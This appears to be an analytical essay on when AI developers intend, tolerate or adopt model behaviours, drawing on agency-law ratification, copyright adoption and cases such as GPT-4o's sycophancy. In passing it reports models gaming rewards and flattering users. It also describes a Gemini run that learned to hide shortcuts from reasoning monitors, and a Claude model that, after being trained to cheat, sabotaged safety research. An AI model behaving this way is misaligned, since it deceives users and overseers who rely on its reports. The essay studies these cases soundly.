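Leaving a known fault in place is weak evidence that a team has adopted it, because repairs take staff time. In the earlier calculation, the TOLERATED team disliked the praise by 2 points on a scale where good ratings were worth 10. If a repair took staff time worth 3 points, the team would leave the praise alone and still sincerely dislike it. If the repair took only half a point's worth and the team refused, its claim to dislike the praise that much would be hard to believe. Even then, the team would not necessarily have adopted the praise, since it might be indifferent to it.

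Working to keep a behaviour is much stronger evidence of intent than leaving it in place. Suppose next year's version of the tutor happens to correct mistakes plainly, and the team spends a month training the praise back in. A team that was indifferent to the praise would not do that. It would also be unlikely to add a new test that rejects any version without the praise, or to advertise a tutor that never discourages a child.

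Evidence that a company intended a behaviour has to concern the behaviour itself, not just the model that has it. If a company goes back to last year's AI tutor because the new one gets fractions wrong, it will also bring back the old tutor's praise for students, whether or not it wants that praise.

If the team adds encouragement after mistakes to its brief, the praise becomes part of the standard for the next model. Listing the praise as a known fault, with a date for the repair, suggests that the team is only tolerating it. The developers of Agaram 2.5B did something similar when they reported the fault they had waived. OpenAI did neither with its goblins. Once it had traced the habit, it filtered creature words out of the training data.

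A team's reasons for keeping a behaviour can also change after the decision. The team might leave the praise in because everyone is busy, then cancel the planned fix after learning that parents love the praise. Adoption begins when the praise becomes a reason for keeping the tutor, which may be long after someone first noticed it.

### Approving an act afterwards

Courts have had to decide when a person has approved an act that someone else did on their behalf without permission. This later approval is called ratification, and the person who gives it is called the principal. Section 4.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which then has the same effect as if the principal had authorised it beforehand. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*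 quotes this definition.

Section 4.06 also requires the principal to know the material facts. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that consent after the event must be specific as well as informed. She gives the example of a lawyer who settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the opposing insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking this payment. The court held that his actions did not clearly amount to ratification, since nothing he signed said that accepting the payment would approve the settlement.

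The judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019) disagreed about how much a principal must know. USA Funds owned student loans and hired Navient to service them, and Navient hired debt collectors. Shyriaa Henderson said that the collectors had used automatic diallers to call her on a number she had never given them. Collectors may lawfully search for a debtor's other phone numbers and may lawfully use automatic diallers, but using a dialler to call a number found that way, without the debtor's consent, can break federal law. USA Funds had found "improper collection practices" in its audits and recommended corrective action, but it did not object when Navient went on using the same collectors.

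Two of the three judges held that a reasonable jury could find ratification. USA Funds had kept the loan payments and had not asked Navient to dismiss these collectors, although it had asked Navient to dismiss others for poor performance. Judge Bybee dissented, pointing out that the audits recorded calls to wrong numbers but not how the collectors had got those numbers or whether they had used automatic diallers. He also thought that asking Navient to correct the problem was the opposite of approving it.

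Both points apply to companies that review their models. If a report to the tutoring team mentions "some odd replies in the fractions unit", the team has learned that something is wrong, but not that the tutor praises wrong answers. If the team orders a repair that fails, the team has not approved of the praise, though that may become harder to believe after the third failed repair.

Courts also infer approval from conduct. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a used-car dealer's salesman slanders a competitor on television, and the dealer congratulates him on his television appearance. The dealer has ratified the slander without mentioning it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, allows jurors to infer approval if a defendant voluntarily keeps the benefits of unauthorised conduct after learning of it. One case it cites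 holds that a principal cannot take the benefits of a transaction and refuse the burdens.

That rule resembles the position of a selector, who must accept or reject a model as a whole. It gives a good reason to hold a company responsible for the tutor's praise if it keeps the tutor's ratings. But the rule is about who bears the consequences, and a principal can accept a burden without wanting it. DeMott notes that principals sometimes ratify only to avoid a greater loss. For example, an agent might lend the principal's money without permission to a borrower who then becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover some of the money, making the best of a bad situation as the TOLERATED team does with its tutor. Under American law, filing the claim does not release the agent from liability to the principal.

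Ratification also requires less knowledge than adoption, at least in some courts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with complete knowledge of the relevant events. In *Henderson*, however, the majority also accepted wilful ignorance, where the principal knows that it lacks the facts and goes ahead anyway. A tutoring team that suspected the praise was occurring and kept the model without checking could ratify the praise in this sense. It would not have adopted the praise, because the team only suspected the behaviour and had no use for it, so the behaviour was not among its reasons for keeping the model.

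The comparison with agency law has limits. Ratification normally requires someone who acted, or claimed to act, for the principal, and a chatbot probably does not qualify. A human agent may also take the principal's silence as permission, while a model's weights stay the same whether or not its developer objects. The developer's staff are the people most likely to draw a conclusion from silence. An engineer who reports the praise twice and hears nothing may reasonably decide that the managers are content with it.

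Ratification applies to a single past act, while a model repeats its habits every day. DeMott mentions a rule that fits this better. If a principal knows that an agent has done something before and does not object, that helps show that the agent has authority to do it again. By the same reasoning, a company that reads the teacher's transcripts and does nothing has permitted later lessons like them, even if it dislikes them.

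### Accidents that an author keeps

Copyright cases deal with adoption more directly, because artists often keep their accidents. In the Second Circuit's *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc. et al* (1951), a publisher claimed copyright in mezzotints, a kind of engraving, that reproduced old paintings. The defendants had copied the mezzotints and argued that these were only copies too. The court found that the engravers had contributed enough of their own. It added that the copyrights would be valid even if the differences from the paintings were inadvertent. Bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might cause an engraver to produce something new, and the author "may adopt it as his and copyright it".

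The court did not need this remark to reach its result, since there was evidence that the engravers had not meant to imitate the paintings closely. In a footnote, the court retells Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right. He threw his sponge at the picture in a rage, and the splash produced the foam he wanted.

The painter had been trying to paint foam, while the engraver startled by thunder didn't want the new line until he saw it. If either of them likes the mark and leaves it there, from then on he intends the picture to have it, although he didn't intend to make it when his hand moved. The SOUGHT team is in the same position if it discovers the praise in a finished model and keeps the model because of the praise.

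Image generators have since made it easy to produce accidents and keep the good ones. A user types a description, looks at the result, and tries again until an image seems right. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) considers whether choosing an image this way makes the user its author. It traces the idea of "authorship by adoption" to *Alfred Bell*. One group that commented to the Office compared the user to an artist who keeps dabbing paint on a canvas until it matches their vision. The Authors Guild compared the user to someone who keeps spinning a roulette wheel.

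The Copyright Office concluded that adopting an output is not enough on its own to make someone its author. It described revising a prompt as "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more images to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The painter Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop would land, but he chose the colours, the number of layers and the depth of texture, and his own movements put the paint on the canvas. The Office therefore bases authorship on how much control a person has, not on whether they could predict the result.

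To illustrate users' lack of control over the output, the Copyright Office asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system determined the cat's colouring and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. A user who kept this image would not have authored the hand. Whether they intended the published picture to include it depends on whether they noticed it and what they thought of it.

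Daniel Gervais, a law professor whom the Copyright Office quotes, imagines walking into a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset. He is clearly right that finding one that fits his idea does not make him its author, but if he buys it for his living room, he intends to have an elephant at sunset on his wall. Columbia University's Kernochan Center argued that if every prompt produces a new random result, it is hard to find the intent that directing a work implies. This is a good objection to the claim that the user intentionally made each detail, but a much weaker one to the claim that the user intentionally kept the details they looked at and liked.

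Courts have not yet settled how far selecting an AI's output makes someone its author. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned a work that an AI system had supposedly made without human help. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), it now appears settled that AI itself cannot be an author. *Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to model selection. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to produce the image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains that he compares the image generator to a camera, while the Copyright Office says that copyright protects only expression that a human authored. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (July 2026) reported that Allen was still asking a federal court in Colorado to overturn the Office's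 refusal to register the work.

If Allen loses, that won't mean he submitted the winning image unintentionally. Similarly, a company can truthfully say that nobody wrote a model's behaviour and still have intended the released model to behave that way.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a case where people had warnings before a release and much clearer knowledge afterwards. The company published two accounts within about a week of the release. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April 2025 and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It says that the company wanted ChatGPT to be useful and supportive, and that such qualities can have "unintended side effects". The second, from 2 May, details the training, testing and release.

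OpenAI usually builds an update from many small changes, which it tests separately, combines and then tests together. This update contained changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks they may have caused the sycophancy together. One of them was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI also believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

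The combined model did well in the A/B test. Its results on offline tests, which use prepared questions, were generally good too, including on tests of behaviour. But OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and the company's written principles for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". These testers found the update slightly off but did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The decision-makers then had to weigh good results against a vague complaint. They released the model because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision the company now calls "the wrong call".

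The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early reactions over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as the company expected. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

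On this account, OpenAI's case was close to UNNOTICED until the testers spoke. The test results may have favoured the model because it flattered people, but nobody deciding on its release had identified flattery as the reason. The testers' warning changed what the company ought to have done next more than what it intended. "It feels off" was a reason to investigate, especially as staff had already discussed sycophancy as a risk, but hearing it did not amount to knowing that the model flattered people. Judge Bybee similarly thought that a note about a wrong number did not amount to knowledge of illegal dialling.

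The New York Times account by Hill and Valentino-DeVries would support a harsher verdict if the decision-makers had heard that the problem was sycophancy. They would then have released the model either despite the flattery, as in TOLERATED, or because they thought it brought users back, as in USED. The two published accounts do not establish which case would apply. OpenAI says it released the model because users liked it, but that doesn't show what the decision-makers thought users liked about it.

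| Stage | What the decision-makers knew | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the testers' warning | Good test results and a general risk of sycophancy | UNNOTICED |
| Release, on OpenAI's account | Also that the model felt off to some testers | UNNOTICED, with a reason to investigate |
| Release, if they had heard about the flattery | That this model flattered users | TOLERATED or USED |
| From Sunday 27 April | That the model was too flattering | None, since OpenAI withdrew it |

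The withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI did not adopt the flattery after the public noticed it. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI deliberately kept the flattery when it released the model. A company that had kept it to please users would also have withdrawn the model once users complained, because the flattery was no longer pleasing them.

OpenAI replaced the model with an earlier version that it describes as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also too flattering, and OpenAI accepted this to keep the model's other improvements. If so, OpenAI withdrew one flattering model but knowingly tolerated some flattery in another. The second decision is the clearer case of keeping a behaviour after noticing it, although OpenAI reportedly made it for a reason unrelated to flattery.

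### When some people notice and others decide

The GPT-4o case also raises the question of whose knowledge counts as the company's. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions through its decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. In his view, a decision that comes through this structure and carries out company policy belongs to the company, even if some staff disagree.

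On French's view, the testers' impression counted in OpenAI's decision because vibe checks were part of the review. A worry that stayed in a chat channel would not count unless the company's rules required someone to pass it on. This seems right for intention, since a company has not adopted the tutor's praise just because one engineer privately enjoys it.

Even people who decide together can have different beliefs. Christian List and Philip Pettit show in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can reach inconsistent conclusions by taking a majority vote on each question. Suppose three managers choose the tutor. A manager can rely on the praise to raise the ratings only if they believe both that the tutor gives praise and that the praise raises the ratings.

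| Manager | Does the tutor praise wrong answers? | Does such praise raise ratings? | Is the praise a reason to keep the tutor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the managers accept each belief, but only one accepts both. If they vote on the first two questions and plan around the answers, the company as a group is relying on the praise. The company would then be in USED, although two of its three managers would deny keeping the tutor for its praise. If they vote only on whether to keep the tutor, all three may say yes, but the group has no position on praise. It is then most accurate to say that one manager intended the praise, one tolerated it and one did not know about it.

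American courts sometimes treat a company's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the appeals court approved a jury instruction to that effect. The bank had failed to report withdrawals by a customer who repeatedly took out more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The rule stops a company from escaping responsibility by dividing information among departments.

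Adding up what different people know works less well for establishing intention. Suppose a tester knows that the tutor praises mistakes, an analyst knows that praise raises ratings, and a director wants high ratings. Together they have everything the USED team has, but if they never talk to one another, nobody is keeping the tutor because it praises mistakes. The company may be badly run and fully liable, but showing that it intended the praise would require finding a person with authority, or a shared decision, that connected the three facts.

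A company could keep those facts apart on purpose. The majority in *Henderson* thought the record suggested that USA Funds had arranged its dealings with Navient and the collectors to stay ignorant. Such a company intends to stay ignorant, like a team that skips a test to avoid learning the result, but that doesn't mean it has adopted whatever it would have found.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, to consider testers' impressions as well as measurements, and to let behavioural problems block a release. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. If these changes work as described, the company will less often be able to say that the people approving a launch did not know about a behaviour. But unless they record their reasons, their approval won't show whether they wanted the behaviour or only tolerated it.

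### Leaving a default trait alone

Much of what a company learns about its models never leads to a formal decision. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic writes that it has to decide when to actively shape Claude's attitudes and behaviour, and when to leave them to ordinary training data and how the model generalises from it. The company does not assume that a trait it leaves alone is safer, or more truly Claude's own, than one it trains. It says that it is still working out its policy, and that it is responsible for inaction too.

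This is sound as a claim about responsibility. There is no obvious reason to hold a developer less responsible for a trait it knows about and can change just because the trait was already there. If an AI tutor learns from ordinary text to praise mistakes and the company leaves the habit in, pupils learn the same wrong sums as they would if the company had trained the habit deliberately.

Whether a developer intends a trait depends on why it left the trait alone. Suppose a developer finds that its model apologises often. If it likes the apologies and so cancels a plan to train them away, it has adopted them. If it fears that such training would make the model rude, it intends to avoid the rudeness and only tolerates the apologies. If it wants the model's manners to develop without interference, whatever they turn out to be, it intends to leave them alone but doesn't intend the apologies in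 particular, since it would have left a different habit alone for the same reason.

DeMott is similarly cautious about silence in agency law. A principal who learns of an unauthorised act and says nothing has not consented to it by silence alone. Silence can amount to consent if past dealings have given the other side reason to read it that way, or if the principal also keeps the benefits. Hilbert calls his last layer of responsibility, the care that users and operators owe after release, "ratification". That word is too strong for traits that nobody has noticed, because nobody has given informed approval.

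A language model has more default traits than anyone could list, and its developer has never discussed most of them. If a developer has a policy of leaving defaults alone unless they cause trouble, it can fairly be held responsible for the results, but it has not made a separate choice about each trait. The UNNOTICED team made no choice about praise until it received the teacher's transcripts. Leaving the praise in place after that was a choice, and the team's reasons for it determine whether the praise is now intended.

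## What "unintended behaviour" can mean

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had flattered people "in ways that were not intended". AI safety researchers had already used the word "intended" for years to define their subject, but their definitions differ over whose intention counts and when that person must have had it.

### Designers, scores and operators

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can emerge when people give an AI system the wrong objective, are careless about how it learns or make other errors in building it. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If people reward the robot for an office free of mess, it might disable its own vision so that it never finds any.

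Here, "intended" means intended by the designer before the system exists. Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a situation in which a designer "had in mind" some objective, perhaps only informally, and the finished system produced "harmful and unexpected results". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) starts from this description when it compares three problems from their agenda with real cases.

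"Unexpected" is a stronger condition than "unintended". The TOLERATED team's tutor has a habit that is unintended and harmful, which meets the definition of an accident, but the team expected it, so it does not fit the description. This difference mattered little to an agenda about designers who fail to foresee problems, but it matters more now that companies publish long documents about the faults of models they are releasing.

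In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behaviour that meets the objective as written but misses the outcome the designer intended. In one experiment, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

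The designer again has the intention beforehand, but may never have thought about much of what it covers. A fuller specification for the Lego task would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face. Probably nobody on the team had considered that the arm might flip the block, but we still say that the flip went against their intention, because an upturned block on the table is not a stack. The arm's motors presumably also made a noise that nobody intended, but the noise did not interfere with anything the designers were trying to do. So "unintended" can mean just that nobody had an intention about a behaviour, or that the behaviour defeats an intention, and only the second is a reason to call it a failure.

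Even then, whether a behaviour counts as unintended depends on the researchers' purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use Atari games to test a learning algorithm want to know whether it can reach a high score, so exploiting a loophole is as acceptable to them as any other method.

Researchers can also specify the right objective and still get the wrong behaviour, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster runs into it. It can also collect shields, which protect it from monsters but earn no points. During 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so agents did well by going for shields. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of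 apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced a world without monsters, did not make this mistake.

Shah and colleagues explain this in terms of selection. Training selects a model that scores well on the training data according to a scoring function. Which of the high-scoring models the developer gets depends on chance and on the kinds of solution the network tends to learn. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting still has the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal. An agent that gets stuck because someone has turned its view upside down doesn't count, since it has lost its abilities. A model has a goal, in this sense, if its behaviour solves the corresponding task well, whether or not the model wants anything.

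Under this definition, the scoring function sets the intended goal. That makes the intention easy to find, but it can have odd results. If a company scores its tutors by pupils' ratings, a tutor that wins high ratings from new pupils by praising their mistakes is achieving the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues would call this specification gaming, because the ratings poorly reflected what the company wanted.

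Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, proposed a definition that leaves out the designer. He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This compares the AI's motives when it acts with what the operator wants at that time. Suppose an AI goes out to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano would call this behaviour aligned because the AI was trying to get what the operator wanted.

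Under this definition, a tutor that praised wrong answers could still be aligned, if it believed the company wanted cheerful pupils above all. A tutor that corrected mistakes only to get the company to release it would be misaligned, even though it behaved as the company had hoped. Christiano admits that his definition is very imprecise, partly because nobody knows quite how to apply words like "motive" to an AI. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. For example, evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people spend their lives trying to maximise it.

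### The word in current use

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, under which AI safety aims to find the causes of "unintended behavior in machine learning systems". Unlike the older definitions, this one does not specify whose intention it concerns.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what "developers or users" intended. But developers and users can intend different things. A pupil may want an AI tutor to say that two fifths is right, while the company wants the pupil to learn to add fractions. If diverging from either intention is enough, the tutor is misaligned whatever it replies.

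*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides harms into misuse, where people cause harm deliberately; misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent; and accidents, where people or AI systems cause harm without realising the consequences of their decisions. The TOLERATED team's tutor has no obvious place in this scheme. The team did not set out to harm anyone, and the tutor may just have a habit of opening each reply with praise. But the team knew what would happen, so any harm was not an accident either. Much of what companies knowingly release with faults is hard to classify for the same reason.

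Large AI companies now also publish documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The goals written in these documents can differ from the goals the developers intend. A document can have consequences that nobody foresaw, and developers may leave out an aim that would look bad in print or disagree among themselves about their aims. For example, if a document requires a model always to be honest, one developer may think this rules out statements that are true but misleading, and another may not. The behaviour that training rewards can differ from both the document and the developers' wishes, because whoever or whatever scores the answers may not recognise when one is misleading.

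Engineers who test safety-critical software call unintended behaviour a "bug". Whether misalignment is just a kind of bug was still under discussion in 2026, though much of it is. Some bugs are in the specification, which the system follows but which omits something obvious in hindsight. Others are in the implementation, where the system does not follow a correct specification. Shah and colleagues describe what looks like an implementation bug. They showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. The written instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. When the user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was.

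Bugs and misalignment overlap but are not the same. A medical AI that misses a rare disease it never learned about has a bug, but nobody would call it misaligned. A misaligned model might behave well because it recognises that someone is testing it, whereas ordinary bugs do not adapt to the people looking for them. Finding that a behaviour is a bug also does not show that it surprised the developers, since companies often release software with known bugs.

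### Five senses

People who call a model's behaviour unintended usually mean one or more of these things:

- Not written. Nobody put the behaviour into code, instructions, training examples or a reward with that behaviour in mind.
- Not foreseen. The people who chose the model did not expect the behaviour when they chose it.
- Not wanted. They would rather the model lacked the behaviour, even counting whatever they think it brings them.
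- Not selected for. The behaviour did not help cause them to keep the model and, during training, did not earn the reward that strengthened it.
- Contrary to the brief. The statement of what the model is supposed to do, made before selection, rules the behaviour out, either expressly or by clear implication.

The first of these is a poor excuse, because it is true of nearly everything a language model does, including the things its developers are proudest of. Krakovna and colleagues discuss Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody wrote the move, and it surprised human experts, but it was pivotal in the game and exactly the sort of thing the designers wanted from a program built to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say that nobody has an objective way to distinguish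 them. A brief does separate these two, since Move 37 helped to win the game and the flip did not produce a stack. It would help less with a task that the designers could describe only vaguely.

A behaviour can be foreseen but unwanted, like the fault that the developers of Agaram 2.5B waived. It can also be unwanted but selected for. In the video game Coast Runners, the designers wanted an agent to finish a boat race quickly, and they gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks, because the reward selected for that. A behaviour can also be wanted without being selected for. Suppose a company would like a tutor that tells jokes but never checks for them, and the tutor with the best ratings happens to be funny. Unless the jokes helped the ratings, the company did not select for them.

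The table applies the five senses to the tutoring example, with intention in the last row for comparison. "Foreseen" means foreseen when the team chose its model.

| The praise was | SOUGHT | USED | TOLERATED | UNNOTICED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not written | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not foreseen | No | No | No | Yes |
| Not wanted | No | No | Yes | The team had no view |
| Not selected for | No | Only if it did not raise ratings | Only if it did not raise ratings | Only if it did not raise ratings |
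| Contrary to the brief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not intended | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of these entries need defending. The USED team dislikes the praise, but it would rather keep it because it thinks ratings would fall without it. In that sense it wants the praise, much as people want an operation. The entry for SOUGHT under the brief is more open to argument. The brief asked for a model that helps pupils learn and keeps them willing to practise. The praise fails the first aim, even if the SOUGHT team could say it serves the second, because a child who goes away believing that a half and a third make two fifths has not been helped much to learn.

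No row above the last one matches it. "Not foreseen" is wrong for the TOLERATED team, which expected the praise but didn't intend it. "Not wanted" is closer, but it can't be applied to a team that has never noticed the behaviour. It also fails when a team notices something and doesn't care. If the staff know that the tutor uses football examples but have no opinion about football, the examples are neither unwanted nor intended.

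The mismatch is worst in the SOUGHT column. That team kept its model because of the praise, yet its company could give the wrong impression by truthfully calling the praise unintended in two senses, since nobody wrote it and the brief rules it out. The USED team could do the same, and could add a third sense if it was wrong about what pupils liked.

A claim that a behaviour was unintended also needs to specify the time and the exact behaviour. OpenAI might not have foreseen GPT-4o's flattery when it designed the update, but it knew about it by the Sunday after release. A team can also expect its tutor to be encouraging without expecting it to congratulate a pupil on two fifths, so whether the team foresaw the behaviour depends on which of these is meant.

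### Conversations that turned spiritual

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that when copies of the model talked to each other at length, their conversations tended to drift towards spiritual themes. Few people would have predicted this behaviour, and the company wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

That phrase is only about whether anyone wrote the behaviour. The drift surprised Anthropic during testing, but a system card describes a model that the company is releasing. Anthropic therefore knew about the drift by the time of release, which is the point that matters for a selector, and released the model anyway.

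It is harder to say whether training selected for the drift. Training might have rewarded warmth, curiosity and agreement in conversations with people, and two copies that keep agreeing with each other could reach themes that neither would reach with a human user. If so, the spiritual themes came along with traits that training selected for, as the jokes came along with the praise. This is a guess, and to test it someone would have to train versions with less of each trait and have copies of each version talk to each other.

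The drift also isn't clearly contrary to any brief. A description of a helpful assistant barely covers what two assistants should discuss when nobody has given them a task. The drift might be contrary to the brief if a company set copies of the model to work together on its accounts and they discussed the universe instead.

"Without intentional training" also leaves open what Anthropic thought of the drift. The company could have disliked it, enjoyed it or had no strong feelings. It could even have adopted the behaviour after finding it, though nothing in the phrase suggests that it did. Anthropic most likely released the model for its other abilities and not because of the drift, but that conclusion is based on what people generally want from an assistant, not on the phrase.

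### A penalty in the wrong place

In the spiritual case, Anthropic trained its model deliberately and got a result it had not planned. Google has described a case where the training itself contained a mistake. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a high score without doing the task properly.

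Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the effects in a small training run that did not contribute to any model Google offers the public. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that applied the pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

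That second run makes this a much clearer case than the spiritual drift. It is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the silence about shortcuts, so training selected for that silence. The evidence does not show that the penalty also made shortcuts more common. The ordinary reward for high scores could have done that.

The silent shortcuts were unwritten, unwanted and presumably contrary to any brief Google had for the model, but they were selected for. Whether they were unforeseen depends on how specifically they are described. Nobody could have expected this particular result from a penalty nobody knew about. But OpenAI's earlier experiment with a monitor had shown that a model under this kind of pressure can learn to hide its cheating, and a researcher who knew about the misplaced penalty could have roughly predicted its effect.

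Google's mistake also differs from the others in this report because the developers did not mean to do the thing that caused the result. When the tutoring team ran its ratings test, or OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, people did something on purpose and it had an unintended result. The five senses don't cover this difference, because they all describe the behaviour and not how the developers came to cause it. The difference affects the remedy, since a company that applied a penalty by accident needs to check its training code, but checking the code won't help a company that deliberately chose a bad test and needs a better one.

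Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If Google started penalising it now, it could hardly say that it had not foreseen the resulting silence in the model's reasoning.

### Human-like behaviour as a default

Some behaviour arises without anyone planning it or making a mistake. Anthropic argues, in what it calls the persona selection model, that an AI assistant's human-like character comes mostly from pretraining. To predict how a story or a conversation will continue, a network has to simulate the people in it, and Anthropic calls these simulated characters personas. When a document is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the network simulates the assistant, and this is the character users meet. Post-training then makes the character more knowledgeable and helpful, but on this theory it stays within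 the range of personas the network has already learned.

Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and to converse naturally, but it says it would not know how to build an assistant that was not human-like. If that is right, the base distribution already makes every candidate it could train human-like, so choosing among the candidates could not select for that trait.

Being human-like is therefore unwritten, except where Anthropic has trained particular kinds of warmth, and Anthropic does not select for it among the candidates. But Anthropic certainly foresees it and, judging by Claude's training, wants a good deal of it, so calling the whole trait unintended would be misleading. Anthropic could also have released no assistant at all, and a human-like manner may well be one of its reasons for offering Claude to people who want to chat.

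The general trait also brings particular behaviours that nobody would want. Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and red tie. A company that knows its model simulates human characters can foresee that the model will sometimes describe itself as a person, but not details such as the tie. The company probably should have expected the false promise, because it was an instance of the model describing itself as a person.

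In one experiment, Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, and the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The researchers had meant to teach it to cheat, but the other behaviour seemed bizarre. According to the persona selection model, the network inferred what sort of character cheats on coding tasks and took on other traits of that character, such as malice.

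The remedy was to explicitly ask the model to cheat during training. Because the user had requested the cheating, it no longer implied that the assistant was malicious, and the model stopped talking about world domination. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

The researchers wanted the model to cheat in both versions of the training, but the instructions called for cheating in only one. So what a model learns from a behaviour can depend on whether it goes against the instructions, even if the developers' intention is the same. A developer who rewards something that the instructions forbid may be teaching the model more than that one habit.

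Anthropic is confident that the theory explains an important part of how assistants behave, but not that it explains everything. Post-training might also give a model goals that do not belong to any persona. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Anthropic expects the increase to continue, which could make later models less like characters from human writing. Keeping a human-like manner would then be more of a choice, and developers could less plausibly claim that it was there by default.

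### Replacing the word or keeping it

Because "unintended" covers so much, one proposal is to drop the word. When explaining a model's behaviour, a company would instead state what it tested for, what it knew and what it accepted. The TOLERATED company would report that it chose among eight models by pupils' ratings and did not test how they handled mistakes. It would add that its staff noticed the praise before release and that it accepted the praise because the alternative had much lower ratings. The UNNOTICED company would report the same first two facts and add that nobody had seen the praise. Parents would learn much more from these statements than from being told in both cases that the praise was unintended.

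A statement like this also helps identify a fix. If the company never tested for the behaviour, it can add a test. If the test itself favoured the behaviour, another round with the same test will probably produce it again. If staff knew about the behaviour and accepted it, better testing won't fix the problem, and someone has to persuade the company that it made the wrong trade-off.

But three facts are not quite enough. The SOUGHT, USED and TOLERATED companies all knew about the praise and accepted it, so they could publish identical statements. The statement must also include whether the behaviour was among the reasons for keeping the model, because that decides whether the company intended it. This fourth fact is the hardest for outsiders to check and the one a company has most reason to distort.

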